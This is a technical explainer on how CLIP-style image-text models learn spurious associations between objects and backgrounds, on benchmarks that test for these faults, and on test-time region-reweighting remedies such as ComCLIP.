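# Spurious relations in image-text models and the reweighting of image regions at test time

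## How image-text models learn misleading associations

An image-text model scores how well a picture and a piece of text fit together. It has one encoder for images and one for text, which are trained so that a picture and its caption produce similar vectors. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the standard example. People use such models to sort photographs into categories and to search image collections by description, and many larger systems use CLIP's image encoder to process images.

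An image-text model can give a high score to a text that states something the picture doesn't show. Some things, such as ducks and ponds, appear together so often in the training data that a picture of one raises the score for text about the other. This association is a *spurious relation* when it misleads the model about pictures that show one without the other. *Region reweighting* is a family of remedies that leave the trained model unchanged and adjust, for each picture, how much each part of the image contributes to its score. Whether it can help in a given case depends on how the misleading association came to affect the score.

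### Two encoders and one score

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The image encoder, in its most common form, cuts the picture into small squares and computes a vector for each, a *patch feature*. *Pooling* then combines the patch features into a single vector, the *embedding* of the image. The text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. After scaling both vectors to length one, the model takes their inner product, the *cosine similarity*:

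$$s = v \cdot t$$

Here $v$ is the image embedding and $t$ is the text embedding. A value of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The image encoder has no access to the caption, so $v$ must already contain anything the caption might mention, in a form that an inner product can detect.

*Zero-shot classification* uses this score to label images without any training on the task. The user writes each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}.", embeds the sentences and the image, and picks the class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity to the image. CLIP reached 76.2% this way on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand classes, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. The procedure does not check which part of the image produced the highest score.

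### What the training loss asks for

In each training step CLIP takes a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs and computes the score $s_{ij}$ of every image $i$ with every caption $j$. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768. The *contrastive loss* is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

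where $\tau$, the temperature, is a learned number that sets how sharply the model reacts to small differences in score. The first logarithm grades the model on finding the right caption for image $i$ among all the captions in the batch, and the second on finding the right image for caption $i$.

The loss depends only on the scores. With $s_{ij}$ in its numerator, the fraction inside the first logarithm is the probability $p_{ij}$ that the model gives to caption $j$ for image $i$. The derivative of $-\log p_{ii}$ with respect to $s_{ij}$ is $p_{ij}/\tau$ for a wrong caption and $(p_{ii}-1)/\tau$ for the right one. Once $p_{ii}$ is close to 1, all of these derivatives are close to zero and the pair barely changes the model any further, whichever cue separated it from the rest.

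In a batch of thousands of unrelated pictures, the words "frisbee" and "dog" are usually enough to match the caption "a man throws a frisbee to a dog" to its photograph. Who throws and who catches would matter only if the batch also held a picture of the same three things in another arrangement, and a random batch rarely does. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a study of models that pair sound with text, argues that the make-up of the batch determines which attribute a model learns, not just how fast it learns.

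Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* by overlaying a unique, meaningless number on each image and appending the same number to its captions. They fine-tuned CLIP on this data and trained a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch. Both models matched images and captions perfectly when the numbers were present at evaluation. Without the numbers, VSE++ scored zero and CLIP did worse than before fine-tuning. As a control, they put numbers only on the images or only in the captions, where they could not help with matching. CLIP's results then held up, so its earlier drop was not simply due to the numbers covering important parts of the images. Two training methods meant to prevent such shortcuts recovered only part of the lost performance.

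A printed tag is a far cleaner cue than anything in an ordinary photograph, and the datasets were small. The experiment therefore shows that the loss allows a model to learn such shortcuts, but not how much they affected CLIP's original training. Evidence also suggests that training on captions makes models less reliant on shortcuts than training on bare class labels. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) found that a network trained on labels with planted shortcuts failed completely when those shortcuts were manipulated, while a CLIP-style model stayed relatively robust. A proposed explanation is that a single accidental cue is less useful for matching a nuanced text than for predicting a yes-or-no label. This protection is limited because captions leave out much of what an image shows.

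### Two faults that look alike

Spurious relations show up in two kinds of error. In the first, which may be called the *background fault*, the model recognises an object by its usual setting. For example, it labels a bird over water "waterbird" whatever its species. In the second, the *relation fault*, the model matches an image to a caption by the objects that usually go with the caption's words and ignores the relation the caption states.

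The usual test for the background fault is Waterbirds, a set of composite images whose makers pasted cut-out birds onto photographs of water or land. Researchers report accuracy for each combination of bird and background, and the lowest of the four is the *worst-group accuracy*. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, give these zero-shot figures for four CLIP models, from the smallest to the largest:

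| Image encoder | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 88.5% | 34.6% | 59.0% | 94.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.6% | 63.8% | 50.9% | 86.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | 95.3% | 52.5% | 71.0% | 92.5% |
| ViT-H/14 | 96.3% | 71.7% | 41.3% | 68.9% |

None of these models had trained on Waterbirds, so the association came from the web data. Accuracy falls by 22 to 54 points when the same kind of bird appears on the unusual background. The largest model (last row) also misses nearly a third of waterbirds on water, which suggests a general tendency to answer "landbird" in addition to the influence of the background. Worst-group accuracy alone would not show this tendency, and a method that only changed it could raise worst-group accuracy without making the model less dependent on the background.

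The same misleading association appears in the embeddings. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each group of images was from the text "a photo of a waterbird", using a distance that accounts for the group's spread. Images of landbirds on water were closer to the text than images of waterbirds on land.

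The problem also occurs with real photographs, though composite images might exaggerate it. The CounterAnimal dataset, described in *SwordBench* (2026), sorts photographs of animals by whether the background is typical, and CLIP is significantly less accurate on atypical cases such as polar bears on grass. Newer models have the problem too. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 31.5% for CLIP and 70.6% for Qwen3-VL, a model that generates text, although the prompt told Qwen3-VL to ignore the background.

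*ComCLIP* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2022), which proposed one of the early region-reweighting methods, gives a good example of the relation fault. The caption has a man with a frisbee, but CLIP gives the higher score to a picture with a dog. *ComCLIP* attributes this to "frisbee" and "dog" occurring together more often. The wrong picture in this example contains a wrong participant. In purer cases, every object stays the same and only the *predicate*, the verb or relation word, changes ("left of" for "right of"), or there is a *role swap*, as between "a man bites a dog" and "a dog bites a man", so recognising each object correctly doesn't help.

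Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, trace much of this to what people leave out of captions. Someone captioning a photograph will write "a cat and a dog" rather than "a cat left of a dog", because the position is rarely what they want to convey. The researchers searched the captions of LAION-2B, a web dataset of about two billion image-text pairs, for spatial words, checked samples by hand, and estimated that only 0.1% of the captions describe a visible spatial relation. The word "black" alone appears in 3.2%. On a test with four spatial relations, where guessing gives 25%, CLIP models of five sizes scored between 26.0% and 30.6%. Larger models did no better overall, and more training data did not help either.

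Scarce captions may not fully explain why models confuse left and right. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, find that left-right information can be lost in pooling, or can remain in the image embedding in a form that the cosine score cannot capture. Region reweighting can reduce the influence of a misleading background such as water, but it has no corresponding region to adjust for "left of".

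### How strongly two things go together

Raw counts are a poor measure of association, since common things occur with everything. *Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) corrects for that by comparing how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,z)=\log\frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)}$$

Suppose, with invented counts, that "frisbee" appears in 1,000 of a million captions, "dog" in 20,000, and both in 400. If the words were independent, about 20 captions would contain both. The count of 400 is twenty times that, so the PMI is $\log 20 \approx 3.0$. A PMI of zero means no association, and a negative PMI means the words appear together less often than they would if independent.

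Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how much more often words appear together than chance would predict, using pointwise mutual information (PMI) for pairs drawn from 21,718 words in the captions of LAION-400M. They generated about 200,000 images, each showing an ImageNet object with a second thing, and asked a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M to name the ImageNet object. Accuracy rose almost linearly with the pair's PMI (a correlation of 0.97) and was 14 points higher for the top 5% of pairs than for the bottom 5%. This gap narrowed only from 14.8 points in the smallest model to 13.4 in the largest.

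Generated images of unusual pairs might themselves look odd, so Qu and Xie also took real ImageNet photographs and pasted in a small picture of a second object, at most a tenth of the original's size. The correlation was weaker, at 0.75, but the gap was still 10 points. The main object was the same in both conditions, so its rarity cannot explain the result. It remains uncertain how well the words in captions reflect what the images contain. If people leave the obvious out of captions, as Kamath and colleagues argue, the water under a duck will often go unmentioned, and a PMI computed from captions will understate the association between ducks and water.

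Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) conclude, however, that CLIP learns objects independently of one another. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, they selected test images whose combination of objects never occurred in the model's training data, although each object did. CLIP retrieved these images nearly as well as images with familiar combinations, and how often the individual objects appeared in training predicted its success.

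The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Wiedemer and colleagues counted a retrieval as correct if the right item was among the top ten, so each object the model recognised improved its chance of success. Qu and Xie asked for one label while a second object competed for the score. A model can represent each object well and still choose the wrong label because of the second object when the scores are close. In Wiedemer and colleagues' study, "never occurred together" also referred to the complete set of objects in a picture, so a new combination of three or more could contain familiar pairs. The study covered only objects, so its results don't bear on the relation fault.

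### Splitting an embedding into object and context

To say how much of a score comes from the setting, one needs a way to divide the embedding. Peng and colleagues propose this one, for an image $i$ with object $x$ and context $z$:

$$f(i)=e(x)+e(z)+r(x,z)+\eta$$

The object term $e(x)$ is the average embedding of all training images that show $x$, whatever the context. The context term $e(z)$ is the average over all images with context $z$. The interaction $r(x,z)$ is what the average image of that particular pair has beyond the sum of the two, and the remainder $\eta$ is whatever sets this image apart from others of the same pair. Text embeddings split in the same way. Since an inner product distributes over a sum, the score for a class $c$ with text embedding $t_c$ splits too:

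$$S(i,c)=e(x)\cdot t_c+e(z)\cdot t_c+r(x,z)\cdot t_c+\eta\cdot t_c$$

The second term is the score that the scenery earns by itself. It can favour "waterbird" in a picture of an empty lake.

Peng and colleagues then argue that contrastive training enlarges the troublesome terms for frequent pairs. To lower the loss, the model must score a waterbird on water above two near misses, a waterbird on land and a landbird on water. When the frequent pair is far more common than the near misses, they do little to offset its effect on training. In the derivation, the interaction terms of image and text then reinforce each other and grow, and the context vector of the image, $e(\text{water})$, moves towards the text vector of the class name, "waterbird". Both effects weaken for rare pairs.

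The direction of the argument is plausible, but the published gradient leaves out the softmax weight of the correct pair. When that weight is included, the pull shrinks towards zero as the pair becomes easy to separate, as in the derivative of the loss above. A frequent pair would then gain its advantage mainly from the number of pulls it receives rather than their strength.

The decomposition also rests on assumptions. It needs finite lists of objects and contexts, embeddings that average to zero over the dataset, and vectors from before the scaling to length one. The proof that the terms are orthogonal, so that they do not overlap, works only if object and context are statistically independent. That is exactly what fails when there is a spurious relation. Suppose that every embedding were simply a bird part plus a scene part, $a(x)+b(z)$, and that 95% of waterbird pictures showed water.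 The "object" term would come out as

$$e(\text{waterbird})=a(\text{waterbird})+0.95\,b(\text{water})+0.05\,b(\text{land})$$

An average over pictures of an object also includes the object's usual surroundings. If the object is usually photographed by a lake, the average already contains most of the lake, and subtracting a context term afterwards does not guarantee that only the object remains. The formula is best read as a way to track where context can enter the score.

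Peng and colleagues test CLIP on real photographs using COCO-GB, a test set balanced between pictures of women and of men. The difference in accuracy between the two varies with the PMI between gender and the other objects in the scene, which supports their account. The overall gap is found mainly in the smaller models. ViT-B/16 was 85.6% accurate on women and 91.8% on men, a gap of 6.2 points, and ViT-B/32 had a gap of 6.0. In the two larger models the gap was only 1.1 and 1.4 points, and in the largest it favoured women.

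### When context outweighs the object

Whether a label flips depends on the margin between the right class and its rival. The example here uses invented numbers for a landbird photographed over water. Landbirds rarely appear with water, so the interaction term is small, and the example omits it along with the remainder.

| Part of the image embedding | Score for "landbird" | Score for "waterbird" |
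|---|---|---|
| Object (the bird) | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Context (the water) | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Total | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The bird shifts the margin toward "landbird" by 0.04, and the water shifts it toward "waterbird" by 0.06. The margin is therefore $0.04-0.06=-0.02$, and the model gives the wrong label even though its evidence about the bird was right. The model is also confident in that label. In CLIP's training, the temperature can multiply scores by up to 100, and at that setting a difference of 0.02 gives "waterbird" a probability of about 88%.

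Halving the contribution of the water reduces the context's push toward "waterbird" to 0.03, which changes the margin to $+0.01$ and makes the label correct. This is the basic idea of using region reweighting to correct the background fault. However, context is often right, and reweighting can then weaken a correct prediction. Over land, the scenery would have added to the correct margin, and halving its contribution would have removed some of that support. The calculation also requires knowing which part of the embedding comes from the water. In a real image encoder, the patch features exchange information before pooling, so the features of patches that cover the bird may also contain information about the lake.

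### What "test-time" and "training-free" mean

A *test-time* method runs when the model receives the image it has to judge. A *training-free* method does not update the model's weights. Both kinds of method can still use other models alongside CLIP. ComCLIP, whose full title includes "training-free", uses GRiT, a separate trained model that finds and describes the objects in an image, and a large language model that helps sort them into subject, object and predicate. One version of the correction that Peng and colleagues propose uses scene descriptions written by a language model.

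Other methods need data instead. The method by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it compares each test image with reference images for every combination of class and background, taken from the training or validation set. Someone who wants to identify birds in a new area would first have to collect such images, including ones of the rare combinations. A detector's errors also affect any method that depends on it. If the detector misses the frisbee, reweighting the regions cannot restore it as a separate region.

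## Testing whether a model reads relations or co-occurrence

Before applying region reweighting, one needs to know which fault the model has. The easiest way to check whether it relies on the background is to measure accuracy by group. Scoring the background alone then shows whether the background favours a class by itself. Relation tests come afterwards, because a model can also fail them by misidentifying the objects.

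### Accuracy by group

The makers of a group test label every image with its class and with one or more context attributes that should not affect the answer. Each combination of labels is a group. Written as a formula, worst-group accuracy (WGA) is

$$\mathrm{WGA}(f)=\min_{g}\ \frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

$D_g$ is the set of test images in group $g$, $f(x)$ is the label the model assigns to image $x$, and the bracketed term is 1 if that label is right and 0 if not. In a test with two classes, random guessing gives about 50% accuracy in every group, while a model that always gives the same answer gets 100% for one class and 0% for the other. A worst-group accuracy far below 50% therefore suggests a systematic bias rather than guessing.

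Waterbirds images show birds pasted onto backgrounds that were chosen independently of the original photographs, so a difference in accuracy between land and water for the same kind of bird comes from the background or the pasting. CelebA consists of over 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The model has to decide whether the hair is blond, and gender is the context attribute. Of the four groups, accuracy is usually lowest for blond men. Because these are real photographs, make-up, hairstyle and lighting may also differ between the groups, and a gap in accuracy does not show which of these cues the model used.

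UrbanCars adds a second context attribute. Each image shows a city or country car pasted onto a city or country background, next to a city or country object such as a traffic light or a cow, which gives eight groups. A fix that suppresses the background but leaves the model dependent on the object will do badly on this dataset. The wording of the class descriptions also matters. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) uses car types such as "sedan" and "pickup" in its prompts, because a phrase like "urban car" would also match a city street.

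Peng and colleagues measured gender gaps on COCO-GB, where gender is the label and everything else in the scene is context. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) found that small changes to non-gender features, such as masking a random object or shifting the colours, alter the measured gender bias. Region reweighting changes how much those features count, so a smaller gap after reweighting does not prove that the gender association is weaker.

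Published baselines for the same model can also differ widely. For CLIP's ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, Peng and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 52.5%, while Wu and Cai (2025) measured 45.3% in *SegDebias*. For ViT-B/16, the figures are 50.9% and 25.8%, respectively. Different model weights or prompts could explain the gaps. Anyone testing a fix should also run the unmodified model with the same weights, prompts and images, and report accuracy for every group.

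Good results on one context test may not carry over to another. Qu and Xie fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet photographs with small objects pasted onto them. On new images of the same kind, the accuracy gap between common and rare pairs fell from 10 points to 1. But on their generated images, accuracy depended on co-occurrence about as much as it did after fine-tuning on unedited photographs.

### Scoring the background alone

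Group accuracy shows that context matters on average, but not which images it affects. The *masked-object test*, which Wu and Cai use to motivate their own fix, looks at individual images:

1. A detector draws a box around the object, and a segmentation model traces its outline.
2. The user masks out the object and encodes what is left, which gives the embedding $v_{\text{rest}}$.
3. The user computes how much the rest of the image favours class 1 over class 2.
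4. The user computes the same difference for the full image and compares the two.

With $t_1$ and $t_2$ as the text embeddings of the classes and all vectors scaled to length one, the two differences are

$$\Delta_{\text{rest}}=v_{\text{rest}}\cdot t_1-v_{\text{rest}}\cdot t_2,\qquad \Delta_{\text{full}}=v_{\text{full}}\cdot t_1-v_{\text{full}}\cdot t_2$$

If $\Delta_{\text{rest}}$ is far from zero, the model scores "waterbird" and "landbird" very differently for a picture with no bird. Wu and Cai plotted the two differences for 1,500 randomly chosen images from Waterbirds and CelebA and found a positive correlation. In CelebA the masked object was the hair, so the "background" included the face.

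This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because it could appear even if the model ignored the background whenever a bird was present. If most waterbirds in the sample were over water, $\Delta_{\text{full}}$ would still rise with $\Delta_{\text{rest}}$, since both would vary with the class. Computing the correlation separately for each class removes this problem, because the label is then constant.

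The mask can also distort the result. A bird-shaped hole still shows the outline of a bird, and few of CLIP's training images had holes. Masking a whole rectangle hides the outline, and masking an equally large area elsewhere shows how much the hole itself changes the score. Even then, $\Delta_{\text{rest}}$ does not measure how many points the background contributed to the full score, because the encoder processes all the patches together and the embedding is rescaled afterwards. A value near zero also does not rule out a background effect. Water might have no effect alone and still change the bird's effect on the score, which is the interaction term in Peng and colleagues' decomposition.

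The reverse test keeps only the object. When Wu and Cai removed everything except the bird, ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy rose from 45.3% to 56.5%, while its average accuracy was 88.9%. The background cannot cause the remaining gap between the two, because it has been removed. The model may be biased towards one of the two labels, or some birds may be harder to recognise as cut-outs. Reweighting the background would probably not fix either problem.

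### Replacing one part of the scene

Ordinary caption retrieval is a poor test of relations. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) shuffled the words in captions from two standard retrieval sets, COCO and Flickr30k. In a separate experiment, they cut the images into pieces and rearranged the pieces. Most models still found the right match nearly as often as before.

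To see what a relation test can detect, it helps to imagine a model that cannot read relations at all. Such a model might add up how well each word of caption $C$ fits image $I$:

$$B(I,C)=\sum_{w\in C}a(w,I)$$

A *bag-of-words* score does not depend on word order. If a model using such a score can pass a test, passing that test is not evidence that a model reads relations.

In SVO-Probes, introduced in *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding* (2021), the model gets one sentence and two images and has to pick the image that fits, so chance accuracy is 50%. The wrong image differs in the subject, the verb or the object. The images come from Google Images searches for subject-verb-object triplets taken from web captions. At least two of three annotators had to agree that an image showed the whole triplet, and annotators also wrote the sentences. ComVG, which Jiang and colleagues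 built to test ComCLIP, has the same format. It contains 5,400 test samples based on 542 images from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with labelled objects and relations.

Suppose the sentence is "a man throws a frisbee" and the wrong image shows a dog with the frisbee. "Frisbee" fits both images but "man" fits only one, so a bag-of-words model picks the right image by finding the man, without using "throws". Replacing the verb makes the test harder, but a model can still pass without identifying who does the action if it associates the verb with a typical pose or place, such as "hitting" with a baseball field.

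Plain CLIP with the ViT-L/14 encoder shows the difference. The table gives its accuracy by the part that differs, together with the number of samples of each type in the full datasets:

| Part that differs | ComVG samples | CLIP on ComVG | SVO-Probes samples | CLIP on SVO-Probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 2,584 | 88.6% | 5,679 | 85.5% |
| Predicate | 1,536 | 68.5% | 23,525 | 80.8% |
| Object | 1,280 | 93.9% | 7,637 | 90.5% |

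The predicate row is the most relevant to the relation fault, and a good average can hide a low score there. Only 28% of the samples in ComVG change the predicate, compared with 64% in SVO-Probes. Different studies may also test different samples from SVO-Probes. Jiang and colleagues could use only about 13,000 because they had problems accessing the rest.

### Role swaps and text-only controls

A bag-of-words model cannot detect a role swap. "The horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" contain the same words, so $B$ is the same for both. The ARO benchmark, by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, uses such pairs in its relation part, which has 23,937 cases covering 48 relations. The model gets an image cropped to the two objects and has to choose between the true caption and the swapped one. A second part, with 28,748 cases, swaps attributes, so that a crouched cat beside an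 open door becomes an open cat beside a crouched door. Chance accuracy is 50% in both parts. In the word-order part, the model has to pick the original caption from five versions, so chance accuracy is 20%.

CLIP does little better than chance on the relation part, but a high score would not prove that a model reads relations. A model can pick the right caption without the picture when the wrong one is implausible, such as one that says the grass is eating the horse. *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (2023) tested this with a text decoder that received zeros in place of the image features. The decoder scored 86.2% on relations, compared with 59.1% for CLIP's ViT-B/32. A captioning model that did receive the image scored 86.6%, so nearly all of its score can come from the text.

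Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found the same weakness in other benchmarks. Two text-only models, one that scores a sentence's plausibility and one that scores its grammar, beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of ten existing tasks. Their own benchmark, *SugarCrepe*, has 7,512 examples in which a model chooses between a true and a false caption, so chance is 50%. ChatGPT wrote the false captions, and people removed any that were true.

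Hsieh and colleagues then balanced the examples by how much higher the true caption scored than the false one for plausibility and for grammar. For every example where the true caption scored higher by some amount, they kept another where it scored lower by the same amount. After this, the two text-only models performed at chance. Balancing also reduced the measured benefit of an existing remedy, which fine-tunes CLIP to reject captions with swapped words. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the remedy raised accuracy on swaps from 68.8% to 94.5% when the older rules generated the false captions, but only from 70.8% to 76.2% on SugarCrepe.

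The balancing, however, only removed the patterns that those two models could detect. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, examined 17 benchmarks, and on SugarCrepe they tested captioning models that received no image at test time. The table compares CLIP's ViT-B/32 with one of these, which they had fine-tuned on COCO, the source of SugarCrepe's images and true captions:

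| How the false caption differs | Examples | CLIP | Captioning model without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object replaced | 1,652 | 90.9% | 71.6% |
| Attribute replaced | 788 | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| Relation replaced | 1,406 | 69.2% | 81.6% |
| Objects swapped | 246 | 61.4% | 74.4% |
| Attributes swapped | 666 | 64.0% | 78.4% |
| Object added | 2,062 | 77.2% | 97.8% |
| Attribute added | 692 | 68.2% | 99.3% |

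CLIP outperforms the text-only model only where a single object or attribute changes. On the relation and swap rows, which matter most here, a method could beat CLIP by a wide margin by recognising which caption sounds more natural. This risk is greater for methods that use a language model. The row for swapped objects has only 246 examples, so its standard error is about three percentage points.

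The simplest control is to give a language model both captions and pick the more probable one. The log-probability of a caption with words or word pieces $c_1,\dots,c_n$ is

$$\log P(C)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(c_i\mid c_1,\dots,c_{i-1})$$

No term in the sum is above zero, so longer captions tend to have lower totals. This effect alone identifies most false captions that add an object. The language model LLaMA-13B gets 92.0% of them right using the total. Dividing the total by $n$ corrects for length but lowers accuracy to 16.3%. This is still a problem for the benchmark, because always choosing the opposite caption would give 83.7%. Udandarao and colleagues recommend several controls because a benchmark filtered with one model can still be easy for another.

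CLIP may score some captions higher whatever the image. To check, a user can replace the image embedding with the average embedding of many unrelated images and rerun the test. Without such a bias, accuracy should be close to chance. If it is well above chance, the user needs to compare the result for the real images with this baseline instead of with chance.

Another control adds a second true caption in different words. For a picture of a dog chasing a cat, SugarCrepe++ includes "the cat is being chased by a dog", and both true captions must score higher than "the cat is chasing a dog". If the three scores are random, the false caption is lowest one time in three, so chance is 33.3%. Peleg, Singh and Hein (2025), in *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning*, report that plain CLIP gets 62.7% of the swaps in SugarCrepe right and 45.7% of those in SugarCrepe++.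 DAC-LLM, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on detailed captions and false variants of them, gets 74.6% and 32.2%, so it beats plain CLIP on SugarCrepe but does no better than chance once the wording varies. The extra caption does not remove every text-only shortcut, because a model can still reject an implausible false caption without using the image.

### Matching two images with two captions

Winoground removes these shortcuts by using images and captions in pairs. Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, had experts write 400 items, each with two images and two captions made of the same words, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Let $s(C_i,I_j)$ be the model's score for caption $i$ with image $j$, where $C_0$ belongs to $I_0$ and $C_1$ to $I_1$. An item counts as correct under each measure as follows:

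- **Text score:** the model picks the right caption for each image, so $s(C_0,I_0)>s(C_1,I_0)$ and $s(C_1,I_1)>s(C_0,I_1)$.
- **Image score:** the model picks the right image for each caption, so $s(C_0,I_0)>s(C_0,I_1)$ and $s(C_1,I_1)>s(C_1,I_0)$.
- **Group score:** all four inequalities hold.

The chance levels assume that the four scores are independent random numbers from the same continuous distribution. The text score requires two correct comparisons. They have no number in common, so each is correct independently with probability one half, and chance is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=25\%$. The same holds for the image score. The group score requires both matching pairs to score higher than both mismatched pairs. There are six equally likely possibilities for which two of the four numbers are highest, and only one is correct, so chance is $\tfrac16\approx16.7\%$.

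A model that scores captions only by how natural they sound gives the same caption the higher score for both images, so its text score is zero. A model that scores the same image higher for both captions gets an image score of zero. The bag-of-words model gives both captions the same score, so it also gets zero on the text and group scores. A model can therefore score below chance without any tendency to reverse relations.

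CLIP's ViT-B/32 had a text score of 30.8%, an image score of 10.5% and a group score of 8.0%. People recruited online scored 89.5%, 88.5% and 85.5%. The geometry of the embeddings offers a likely reason why CLIP's image score is so low. Let $w=v_0-v_1$ be the difference between the two image embeddings. The image score requires

$$t_0\cdot w>0>t_1\cdot w$$

Two captions with the same words often have similar embeddings $t_0$ and $t_1$. The two products are then nearly equal and usually have the same sign, in which case the model picks the same image for both captions.

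A failure on Winoground has several possible causes. In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) found that some items have tiny or blurred objects, use odd wording, or require outside knowledge. In others, a caption fits both images. They identified 171 items without such complications. They also had CLIP search all 800 images for the one matching each caption. The right image came first for 32.9% of captions and was among the top two for 54.4%. One would expect a large jump between these figures from a model that finds the right pair of images but cannot tell them apart. If the right image is not in the top ten, the model has probably failed to recognise the content, and the item reveals little about relations. Diwan and colleagues swap the usual meanings of "text score" and "image score", which can cause errors when results are copied.

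Newer models with two encoders still perform poorly. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports group scores of 13.3% for the largest SigLIP 2 model it tested and 15.2% on the set of 171 items, neither of which is above chance. Near chance, the standard error of a group score is about 1.9 points with 400 items and 2.9 points with 171, so a gain of one or two points may be noise.

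### Whether larger models do better

A user might hope to avoid both faults by choosing a larger model. Sarridis and colleagues tested this on 194 public image-text models with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. They used the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 if they agree completely and 0 if neither tends to rise with the other:

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
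|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of the training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models score higher on ImageNet, but size makes almost no difference on UrbanCars, where two context attributes can mislead the model. ImageNet accuracy is also a poor predictor of UrbanCars performance. Two models with about 83% accuracy on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2% on UrbanCars.

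Larger models are often trained on better data, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. Scaling up raised ImageNet accuracy in 25 of 26 comparisons, by 2.6 points on average. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars fell by 4.2 points on average, but it rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13. The 26 comparisons come from only 11 sets of models, so many share a model. These results are better evidence that size has no predictable effect on worst-group accuracy than that it does harm. In one set, worst-group accuracy went from 82.4% to 34.4% and then to 50.4% as the model grew.

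On UrbanCars, the correlation between model size and accuracy is 0.52 when the background and the extra object both fit the car, but only 0.16 when both conflict with it. This suggests that larger models are better at using helpful context but not much more accurate when the context is misleading.

Training data is a better predictor, but not a reliable one. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the gap to curation alone, but the models also differ in design, and those trained on MetaCLIP2-2.5B, another curated dataset, averaged only 49.7%. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) found that increasing the training data from 10 to 100 billion examples did not reduce a model's association between gender and occupation.

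More data does seem to help models recognise new combinations of objects. Wiedemer and colleagues, who predicted CLIP's success on unseen combinations from how often each object appeared in training, combined the separate frequencies $f(o_k)$ of a test item's objects $o_1,\dots,o_n$ into a geometric mean:

$$f_{\text{avg}}=\left(\prod_{k=1}^{n}f(o_k)\right)^{1/n}$$

The frequency of the combination could not have predicted success, since it was zero for all of these items. The geometric mean gives rare objects a strong influence. If one object appears a million times and another 100 times, $f_{\text{avg}}$ is 10,000, whereas the ordinary average would be about 500,000. A larger dataset can therefore help by including more examples of each rare object, even if the objects never appear together.

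A model can recognise that objects appear together without reading the relation between them. In Hsieh and colleagues' tests, an OpenAI model with 102 million parameters got 91.8% of the examples with a replaced object right, and 61.8% of those with swapped objects. A model with 2.5 billion parameters, trained on five times as much data, got 96.7% and 62.2%. Models trained on very small datasets did worse on both. Kamath and colleagues found no overall benefit from scale on spatial relations, but caution that such trends could change at much larger scales.

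## Adding weighted object regions to the image embedding

A larger model may still have either fault, so a user may prefer to correct the scores of their existing model. One way is to encode the image region of each object named in the caption separately and add these embeddings to that of the whole image. The named objects then contribute more to the image embedding relative to the rest of the scene. ComCLIP introduced this approach in 2022. A 2025 variant, GCLIP, finds and weights the regions differently.

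### Scoring regions one at a time

Earlier work scored regions separately without merging them. *ReCLIP* (Subramanian, Merrill and colleagues, 2022) used CLIP to find the object that a phrase such as "man with backpack" describes. A detector proposes boxes around possible objects. For each box, ReCLIP makes two images, one cropped to the box and one with everything outside the box blurred. It adds their CLIP scores for the phrase and picks the box with the highest total.

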